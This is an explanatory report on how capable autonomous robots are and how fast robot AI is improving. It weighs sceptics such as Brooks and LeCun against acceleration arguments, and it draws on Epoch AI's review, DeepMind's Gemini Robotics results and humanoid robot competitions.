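# How far robot AI has come, and whether early breakthroughs speed up later progress

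## What is the disagreement about?

Robot AI is software that lets a machine perceive, decide and act in the physical world without a human steering it. It is also called embodied AI, to distinguish it from chatbots and other programs that only handle text and images. The field is almost as old as artificial intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), traces it to 1961, by which time Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand picking up and stacking blocks. Factories have used computer-controlled arms for sixty years. But nobody has built a general-purpose robot, meaning one machine that can do most of the manual work people do, in places it has never been before.

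Billions of dollars now go into the attempt, much of it into humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Experienced people disagree about how it is going. Some think that current methods will not produce such a machine and that a useful one is a decade or more away. Others think that the field is close to a point after which each advance makes the next one easier, and that today's modest results are therefore a poor guide to the coming years.

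### Scripts, remote control and practice

An engineer programs the path of a traditional industrial arm in advance, the production line brings every part to the same spot, and the arm repeats the path thousands of times. If a part lies ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. An autonomous robot has to find the part, choose a grip and correct its movement along the way. A robot's shape doesn't show how autonomous it is. A pair of table-mounted grippers sorting unfamiliar parcels is more autonomous than a humanoid performing a memorised dance.

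Roboticists also separate locomotion (moving the robot's own body) from manipulation (handling objects). Dancing is easier for a robot than manipulation because, as the robot builder Brian Machado told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and the robot has to anticipate the response. Most paid physical work is manipulation. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told the same newsletter that manipulation would unlock more than 90% of the value in robotics.

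Locomotion improved first largely because engineers can teach it in simulation. They build a digital copy of the robot and have it try to walk an enormous number of times, with a numerical reward for staying upright and moving as intended. This method, called reinforcement learning, produces a policy, a rule that converts sensor readings into motor commands. Scott Kuindersma, until recently at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that such a policy now handles balance, coordination and collision avoidance, for which engineers used to write equations by hand. New electric motors that give way under impact also helped, since older robots broke when a policy failed in the real world.

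But tasks that work in a simulator can fail in the real world. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* calls this the reality gap and attributes it to friction, soft materials and odd lighting that differ from their digital versions. A crumpled towel, for example, is harder to simulate than a flat floor. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, speaks of a "blind gymnast" problem, which the Hindustan Times explains with a robot that performs its routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

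In teleoperation, a human controls the robot remotely, which is easy to mistake for autonomy on film. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in October 2024, human operators were very probably steering them, according to Understanding AI. Such footage shows something about what the hardware can do, but it is worthless as evidence about the software. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argues in Quanta Magazine that hardware is no longer an excuse, because people can accomplish so much by controlling existing machines. Brooks is less satisfied with the hardware and points out that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

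Teleoperation also supplies training data. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, says that an operator usually repeats an action of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times, and engineers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The start-up Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to train a robot to turn a sock inside out.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

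This kind of imitation used to teach robots one skill at a time. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced the vision-language-action model, a type of robot foundation model. Robot foundation models are large models that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks.

Suppose a robot is told to "put the cup in the sink". The software cuts the current camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and each fragment of the sentence, into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists. The network has usually been trained on a great many pictures and texts from the internet, so it can connect the word "cup" with the right region of the image even though no one has programmed a description of cups. Where a chatbot would produce the next word, the robot model produces numbers that specify a small movement, including how far to shift the hand in each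 direction, how to turn it, and whether to open or close the gripper. The motors carry out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second.

The network learns to link images to movements from demonstrations. Each recorded moment pairs an image and an instruction with what the operator's hand did next, and training adjusts the network until its output comes close to the operator's movements across all the recordings. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that a robot told "I'm thirsty" can now work out that it should find a drink and pick it up, a chain of steps that programmers previously had to write out.

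This training procedure has two limits. The network learns to imitate the operator's movements, which doesn't require it to predict what will happen to the cup. The recordings also consist mostly of positions. Parada acknowledges that these models basically learn to move from one pose to another, with little information about force, though her team has been surprised by how much they can do this way. Frank Park, author of a standard textbook on robotics, thinks the design is fundamentally wrong and will fail, whereas Tedrake wants more data and larger models.

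### Moravec's paradox

People who watch robots tend to misjudge them in a consistent direction. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation in *Mind Children* (1988). Tasks that people find hard had turned out to be easy to automate, and vice versa. Moravec observed that computers of the time could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but no machine could see or move about as well as a one-year-old.

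Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Sight, balance and grasping evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it slow and hard, so they take it for the highest form of intelligence. They judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, but that effort reflects how well evolution has equipped humans for the task and is a poor guide to how much computation or data it requires.

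The paradox persists even though AI has become much better. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, asks in his lecture slides *World Models* (2026) why AI can pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear the dinner table. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at telling which robot feats are impressive. He said that acrobatics are very difficult for a human, whereas picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. A viewer who sees a robot do a backflip may wrongly infer that it could also load a dishwasher, because that would be true of a person.

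The paradox explains why perception and mobility came after chess, and why hands are coming later still, but it doesn't predict how long hands will take. Perception and mobility were Moravec's own examples, and both are now largely solved. Jonathan Hurst, who spun the humanoid maker Agility Robotics out of a university laboratory, said in All-In's *The $1/Hour Worker* (2026), a podcast episode, that perception is "all but solved". Robots now run and do somersaults, though neither Hurst nor Kuindersma would assure Quanta Magazine that a humanoid could manage any staircase or door.

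### The case for doubt

Brooks, LeCun and Hurst all accept that robots have improved. They doubt, for different reasons, that current methods will lead to a generally useful machine.

Brooks points to the history of robot hands. In more than sixty years, researchers have built many human-like hands, but none with general dexterity. A video of a hand doing one task is weak evidence of such dexterity, because the skill does not carry over to the next task. Learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text, but Brooks argues that those successes relied on well-engineered ways of capturing the signal, which do not exist for touch. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

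Brooks also argues that robots can't become exponentially cheaper as digital technology did, because a machine that lifts real loads has to stay big enough to lift them. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks guesses that today's machines are perhaps four times larger than necessary, which would allow their price to fall fourfold at most. That limit already looks low. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, a factor of about 3.6. Some of that fall may reflect a shift towards smaller models, and a falling price doesn't show that the robots can do anything useful.

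LeCun objects that current systems choose actions without being able to predict the results. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called this a very bad way to act. He would replace these systems with world models, which predict how an imagined action would change the present state of the world, so that a robot can compare several options before it moves. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill the dishwasher on the first attempt because the child has such a model. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he added that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful, and that their demonstrations are precomputed. The claim about precomputation is fair for the choreography but too strong for the balancing, which a trained policy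 adjusts from moment to moment.

Hurst argues that language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable record exists of the command each motor should receive for each set of sensor readings. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Hurst calls the belief that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed and expects it to be ten years before robots do useful work in homes.

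### The case for acceleration

Those who make the best opposing case accept nearly every criticism of today's robots. They argue that we should expect robots to be this weak just before a feedback loop starts, and they have several such loops in mind.

One way early breakthroughs could speed up later progress is by bringing in more data. Bernt Børnich, founder of the home-robot company 1X, described a catch-22 on All-In, in which only robots working throughout society can gather enough data, but people will pay for robots only once they are useful. He thinks the way out is a first model trained largely on ordinary video of humans and just good enough to sell. Deepak Pathak of the start-up Skild makes a related argument in Fortune (2026), that whoever deploys first will gain a data flywheel, in which deployed robots supply data that improves the robots and leads to more deployment. Brett Adcock,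 head of the humanoid maker Figure, also sees data as the binding constraint, and TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026) reports that his company plans to spend at least $100 million on it this year.

Another loop relies on AI developed outside robotics. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that language models can already do the reasoning needed to chain short movements into long jobs. Once robots can do the short movements reliably, complex work should follow quickly.

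In a rough note called *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make a more ambitious prediction. They are researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and they expect that once AI has automated most thinking work, robots able to do all physical work would build more robots, with growth that speeds up over time. Brooks's objections are to present methods of training robots, and they might not apply here, because an economy with abundant machine researchers might find other methods. For the same reason, a good year for vision-language-action models would do little to confirm the theory.

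In January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). According to TechSpot (2026), he also said that week that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability "this year."

Threshold arguments predict poor results before the threshold, so those results can't count against them, and they have to be tested some other way. The obvious test is whether a feedback loop has started, for instance whether having more robots in the field makes a company's robots measurably better. Founders' confidence is no substitute for that test, because Huang sells the chips, and Børnich, Adcock and Pathak need customers and investors. The doubters have stakes too. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion for world models, Brooks's builds wheeled warehouse robots, and Hurst's sells humanoids to warehouses and factories rather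 than households.

### Four claims in one word

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "progress", which covers four separate claims.

One disagreement is about what robots can do now and how reliably, meaning the share of attempts that succeed without human help. Physical Intelligence took on a list of fifteen household challenges set by Holson, such as peeling an orange, and demonstrated ten of them. Understanding AI reports that the company's robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

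The rate of improvement is a separate question. The fastest robot's 100-metre time at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026.

Another measure is the number of robots shipped, which Newsroom America puts at about 15,000 humanoids in 2025. A company's shipments can multiply, or stay low for years, whether or not its robots improve.

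The last item is the economic effect, which is the value of the work the robots do. It doesn't necessarily rise with the number of robots, since more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to a count by the firm Counterpoint cited in the Hindustan Times. It also doesn't follow the robot's price very closely. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on putting robots to work buys the robot. If the other $80 stays the same, halving the robot's price lowers the total cost by 10%.

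The level and the rate are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose a six-year-old can read ten of the hundred words on a page. If her uncle says she cannot read yet, he is right about the level. If he concludes from this that she won't be able to read the page by spring, he is inferring a rate from a level. She could read five of the words a month ago and two or three the month before. If the number keeps doubling every month, she will be able to read the whole page in a little over three months. Her father, who has noticed the doubling, may make the opposite mistake and say that she can already read. He may also assume that the doubling will continue, even though she learned the short, common words first and still has the long ones to learn.

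It is also a mistake to combine the rate of progress in one robot skill with the level reached in another. Sprint times measure locomotion, so their improvement can't be used to predict when the 52% for manipulation will reach 99%. Hurst's views look inconsistent only if the four claims are merged. On All-In, he compared the field to a snowball gathering speed downhill, and he rejected the idea of a sudden singularity. He can expect progress to accelerate and still think robots are ten years away from homes.

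## What can robots do without human control today?

Robots have done some jobs commercially for years without human control, but they have never completed others. The most useful comparison is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI that covers fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape and gathered evidence on its reliability, its speed relative to a person and its transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots now at work. They then sorted the tasks into five categories.

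| Category | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the rubbish |
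| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in the real world, within a small area or a limited role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial robots meet the field's safety and quality standards and have proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

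The ratings are judgements from February 2026, based largely on companies' own videos and figures. They also depend on how each task is worded. Cooking, for instance, has to include learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which Rivière and Denain acknowledge is a harder test than the one they set for furniture. They chose only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to assess, so jobs that no company has tried don't appear.

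### How to read a demonstration

Robot companies film their own machines, and even an honest film can be weak evidence of what the machine can do.

Teleoperation is the best-known reason, and it also happens outside publicity events. According to Rivière and Denain, 1X's home robot Neo did not appear to be acting autonomously when the company showed it watering plants. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and that a human had to take control in many unusual situations. Judging how autonomous a robot is therefore requires knowing how often a person stepped in, even when the robot has a real job.

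Editing can hide failures, since a short clip doesn't show how many attempts it took, and speeding up the video hides how slow the robot is. Companies often show bedroom tidying at up to ten times its real speed. Skild's video of a robot putting AirPods into their case changes speed partway through, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. Figure released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages, which is much better evidence because it includes the robot's fumbles.

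Task-specific training is harder to spot. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key, about five times slower than a person. The robot turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that engineers had trained it on those very locks. The film doesn't show whether it can use other keys and locks. Such training can also take a lot of data for a modest result. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. With a messier starting position, it succeeded 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations. Broad training beforehand helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task specialists over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The broad model did at least as well on nearly every task, but engineers had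 still adapted it to those tasks first.

The company also picks the objects. Physical Intelligence's robot can fold shirts, provided that someone has already buttoned them.

Between test attempts, a person usually puts everything back where it started, so the robot doesn't have to deal with the mess from its own failure, as it would in a kitchen. These resets take time and money, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists them among the reasons why testing a robot is more expensive than testing a chatbot. The expense helps explain why many of the percentages reported for robots are based on few attempts.

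Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because the objects, lighting and standard of success differ. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes a remedy that resembles a chess ranking. In a project called RoboArena, volunteers test robot models in pairs, and each model gets a rating based on its wins and losses. People can game these ratings too. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to judge models but often didn't finish the evaluations.

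### Moving around

Navigation is the most mature ability in the review. Small wheeled robots have been delivering Uber Eats meals in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones deliver food in Charlotte and Dallas. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Rivière and Denain call food delivery a pilot because each service covers only a small zone.

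Underwater inspection gets the top rating. The Hydrus, a $45,000 submersible with a two-hour battery, can film pipes and seabeds at depths of up to 300 metres, a job that otherwise needs divers or a remotely operated vehicle. On land, thousands of driverless trucks work at remote mines, and self-driving cars are spreading.

Navigation is ahead of manipulation mainly because it tolerates more error. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. Navigation also benefits from training in simulation, as locomotion does.

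However, there is little data on reliability. Rivière and Denain infer that underwater vehicles succeed well over 99% of the time from the fact that several organisations have used them commercially for years. This is reasonable, since few customers would keep using vehicles that often got lost, but nobody has published the failure rate. There is even less evidence that robots can transfer to new environments. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, but possibly along predetermined routes, and most indoor robots work in buildings that have been mapped for them.

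### Warehouses and factories

Warehouse picking is the only manipulation task with the top rating. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip to a book, a bottle or a bag of sweets. It works at about human speed and calls for human help with the rare item it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, once an employee has brought it to the right place. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and possibly 99.9%. But Amazon had to arrange the surroundings to suit Vulcan, which works in an area closed to people and has a very limited range of movement.

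Package sorting ranks two categories lower. In an uncut, hour-long video from Figure, a humanoid moved parcels between conveyor belts and turned them to expose their barcodes. It handled cardboard boxes quickly and roughly but was gentler with plastic packages, spreading them out so a scanner could read them. Figure claims 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and the test included no new types of package. Rivière and Denain thought it was reliable enough to try in a real warehouse but knew of no warehouse that had tried it.

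Rivière and Denain also argue that slowness isn't the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at a quarter of human speed, Figure's humanoid would do in 20 hours what a person does in five, which is less than one eight-hour shift. To match that shift, a robot could be at most two and a half times slower than the worker, and they describe robots as typically three to ten times slower. Their argument works better for homes, where it matters less if the laundry takes all afternoon.

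How well robots handle cables depends almost entirely on the setting. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. That is impressive if true, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. In a separate experiment, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds over each. But no robot has attempted the task in the review, which is to connect at least three types of cable inside a cramped PC case so that the computer starts up. The rating would have been higher for a task closer to CATL's.

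Furniture assembly is much further off. The robot would have to assemble a piece of furniture such as a dressing table, of a model it had never trained on, in at most four times the time a person needs. The closest anyone has come is a robot at Berkeley that positions the planks of a simple IKEA shelf while a human drives in all the screws. It can handle only one type of plank, and the final plank has handles made for the robot to hold.

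### Housework

Laundry is one of the two chores closest to real use. Physical Intelligence reports that its robot succeeds with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and with 75% of harder items such as jeans. It takes about five times as long as a person for a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans and about twenty times for an inside-out T-shirt. It has also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it.

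DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of endurance. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention, at about 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. For commercial laundry clients, it folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% were good enough to accept. Those numbers are large enough to make the percentages believable, at least for napkins and towels, which are flat and much alike, unlike the contents of a family's laundry basket.

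The other chore, tidying a bedroom, is the clearest case of transfer in this review. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, then tested it in new homes, where it put clothes in the laundry basket and made beds. It did nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. However, it often failed on the first try, so footage of the completed chore makes the robot look more useful than it is.

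To clean a kitchen, a robot must load and start the dishwasher, wash other items and put them away, and clear the surfaces. No robot has done all of this. Figure's humanoid can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the cycle about 40% more slowly than a person, but it doesn't handle forks and knives, and Figure hasn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and stored utensils, in some cases in new homes. They have also cleaned a greasy pan, though the company doesn't say that the kitchen was new to the robot. According to Rivière and Denain, nobody has tested ordinary variations such as dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

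Cooking is in the lowest category. Zippy, a pair of robot arms, cooks meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich. Apart from specialised kitchen appliances, no robot has made pasta or a salad, and none has learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Cooking mistakes, such as burning a steak, are also harder to undo than dropping a towel, which a robot can pick up before starting again.

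### What has changed since February

On 30 July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model for humanoids and two-armed robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as the company's first model to control a whole humanoid, where earlier ones moved only the upper body. When told to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and sets it down in the right place. A second model plans jobs lasting several minutes and tracks whether each step has worked. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster and more precisely.

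DeepMind also published success rates, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports from the company's charts.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
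| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The same robot, with the same hand and light bulb, succeeds 92% of the time at unscrewing the bulb but 36% of the time at screwing it in, presumably because a bulb in its socket is already lined up with the thread. If DeepMind had filmed only the unscrewing, viewers would have had a very different idea of what the hand can do. The company itself calls manipulation with several fingers challenging.

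The text of Parada's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or state whether the team fixed the tasks and the standard of success beforehand. All five results for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 attempts at each task would produce. If that guess is right, the 36% stands for nine successes, and with the usual margin of error the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The differences between the dustpan, the ziplock bag and the rubbish bag could then be due to chance, but the gap between screwing and unscrewing is too wide for that.

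Evidence on transfer is weaker. DeepMind can adapt a smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. But Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated that version mainly on robots that stand still, and its safety assessment leaves out robots that move around. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, also claims that the main model can do tasks it wasn't trained on. This is the most important claim for anyone who wants a general-purpose robot, but the page gives no trial results to support it.

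*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the successor soon afterwards, on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so they don't show the actual success rates. On the dustpan task, for example, a 100% gain would raise the success rate from 32% to 64%, and a 30% gain would raise it to about 42%.

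The more important test took place on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apollo 2 robots were trained for one job, kitting, which meant taking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laying them in trays in the order the cars on the line would need them. They succeeded 96% of the time. Infobae also quotes Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, as saying that the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved from the laboratory to the factory.

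*Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026), from the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, describes the work at both plants as still experimental. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. The company's head of robotics added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. That trade-off may explain much of the gap between the 96% at Mercedes and the scores in the table.

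None of these reports gives the number of attempts, how often a person helped or how the robots' speed compared with a worker's. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, or 960 in 1,000, in which case it would be between roughly 95% and 97%. It is also unclear whether a success means one bracket or a full tray. If it means one bracket and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays would contain a mistake. Even if it means a full tray, one failure in 25 is well above the rate of one in 100 or lower that warehouse robots achieve. Under the review's definitions, the Mercedes test is a pilot, one category above where package sorting was in February.

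### Is the level negligible?

Robots can navigate without human control. They do paid work this way every day, including in some places where people can't safely go. They are limited mostly by the size of their operating zone, the area their map covers, or their battery life.

For manipulation in structured settings, where engineers can choose the objects and arrange the surroundings, the answer is also no, but the range of tasks is narrow. Picking goods, unloading boxes and folding towels work well enough to sell, but most assembly doesn't. Poor transfer matters less in a warehouse than elsewhere, because the warehouse can stay the same. It still limits the value of robot AI, since Rivière and Denain expect an ordinary purpose-built machine to outperform a robot that has learned only one task. Robot AI is worth having where the parts vary too much for a fixed machine but not so much that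 the robot fails, as seems to be the case with loose brackets in a bin.

In unfamiliar homes, "negligible" is close to the truth if it refers to chores a household could leave to a robot without supervision. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing at roughly 88% of household tasks. That figure depends heavily on which tasks are included, so it is compatible with a 95% success rate for folding T-shirts. "Negligible" is too harsh as a description of the research, because Physical Intelligence's robots have folded laundry and made beds in homes they had never seen. Rivière and Denain suggest that a large consumer market would open if a robot costing around $20,000 could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Robots already pass that mark for folding T-shirts and shorts, but not jeans.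 There is no percentage to report for cleaning a whole kitchen because no robot has yet finished the job.

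## How fast have robots been improving?

Measuring how fast robots improve requires running the same test, or a very similar one, at different times. A robot that seals a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts today might have managed 5% a year ago, or 39%. An older result from another laboratory wouldn't show which, because the two tests would differ. Roboticists don't often repeat tests, since new tasks make better videos than old ones. Races are the most exact repeated tests.

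### Races

Beijing hosted the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 and again in August 2026. The 100 metres winner in 2025 took more than 20 seconds, according to Reuters' *China's robots show they can outrun humans* (2026). At the 2026 Games, the record fell three times in five days, from 9.39 seconds to 8.86 and then to 8.64 in the final, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The 1,500 metres results come from the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), and the high jump results come from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

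| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | over 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m | not comparable (2.45 m with a run-up) |

In one year, the best robots became two to three times as good at all three events.

The conditions changed too. Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026) reports that people steered most of the robots at the first Games by remote control, whereas more than 40% of the events in 2026 required full autonomy. That made the second Games harder. But the number of competing robots also grew from about 500 to more than 2,000, and the best of 2,000 will usually beat the best of 500 even if the average robot is no better.

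The winning robots were also highly specialised. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that their builders had removed the hands, wrists and many other joints to save weight. He credits the records mostly to mechanical optimisation, so they don't reflect progress in robot AI alone. The sprinters could accelerate in a straight line but couldn't stop without crashing into a padded barrier. Some threw off sparks, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Almost all the runners had to be carried away on stretchers.

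### The blind gymnast

Dancing has improved about as dramatically as running. At China's televised Spring Festival gala in 2025, robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. At the 2026 gala they did backflips, according to Understanding AI. Robots can practise both dancing and running in simulation, but this training also produces what Jim Fan calls a "blind gymnast", a robot that performs perfectly but fails when there is a kerb in its way.

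Practice in simulation takes seconds and needs only computing power, while each physical attempt takes a robot, a room and hours of real time. So a skill that engineers can teach in simulation improves as fast as software does, as long as the simulation is close enough to reality.

Simulation is usually accurate enough to train a robot to run. Fung (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that a track is predictable, whereas a shirt changes shape as soon as a robot lifts one corner. A small mistake in the simulated friction might slow a runner down, but the same mistake can make a sleeve slip out of the gripper every time, because the robot has practised on cloth that doesn't behave like real cloth.

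Engineers can add specific hazards to the simulation. If a robot trips over kerbs during its kung-fu routine, they can scatter random trip hazards through the virtual world, according to the Hindustan Times. But they have to think of the hazard first, and a kitchen contains far more hazards than a running track.

So a running robot can practise much more easily than one that does chores. But in March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced robot models that worked on real robots after being trained entirely in simulation. The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026) reports that they needed no real-world data. If this approach also works for cloth, food and liquids, robots could begin to get better at handling objects about as fast as they have at running.

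### Holson's two lists

The first Games disappointed Benjie Holson, who thinks people really want robots to help with chores. In September 2025, he set fifteen household challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. The robot had to work autonomously, in a single uncut video at real speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

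Holson picked tasks that he thought the methods at the time couldn't handle. Robots learned by imitating human teleoperators, who couldn't feel forces through the controls and could do little with a robot's fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that the robots were precise to within one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, but turning a key or spreading peanut butter seemed to require a sense of touch.

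The creator of a test for humanoid robots told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he expected a few bronze medals within a month or two and the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. IHMC Robotics claimed the first bronze in October by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Sunday Robotics had a robot roll matched socks. Then, on 22 December, Physical Intelligence showed robots doing ten tasks, including going through a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and cleaning a greasy pan.

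*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest general model by training it further on recordings of each task, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots were slow and finished only 52% of attempts, but on average they got 72% of the way through. They also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count it because they used a metal tool, which broke the rules. For comparison, the engineers gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average.

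In a follow-up post on *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly all the challenges about a year and three months earlier than he expected. He used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away and now says they are at least six years away.

Progress was faster than an expert had predicted, but the forecast could have been wrong because the field sped up or because the forecaster had underestimated where it already stood. Holson's own account points mainly to the second explanation. In a passage quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he says he was wrong to think that the tasks needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence managed with cameras and pincer grippers. A camera near the fingers shows the rubber bending and the bread squashing, and the model can infer the force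 from that. The company says this wasn't even a focused research project and that most of the work was collecting data. Much of the ability was therefore already there and needed only a few hours of recordings to bring it out. The failed check does suggest that the ability was fairly new, because it depended on large-scale training on robot data, which is recent.

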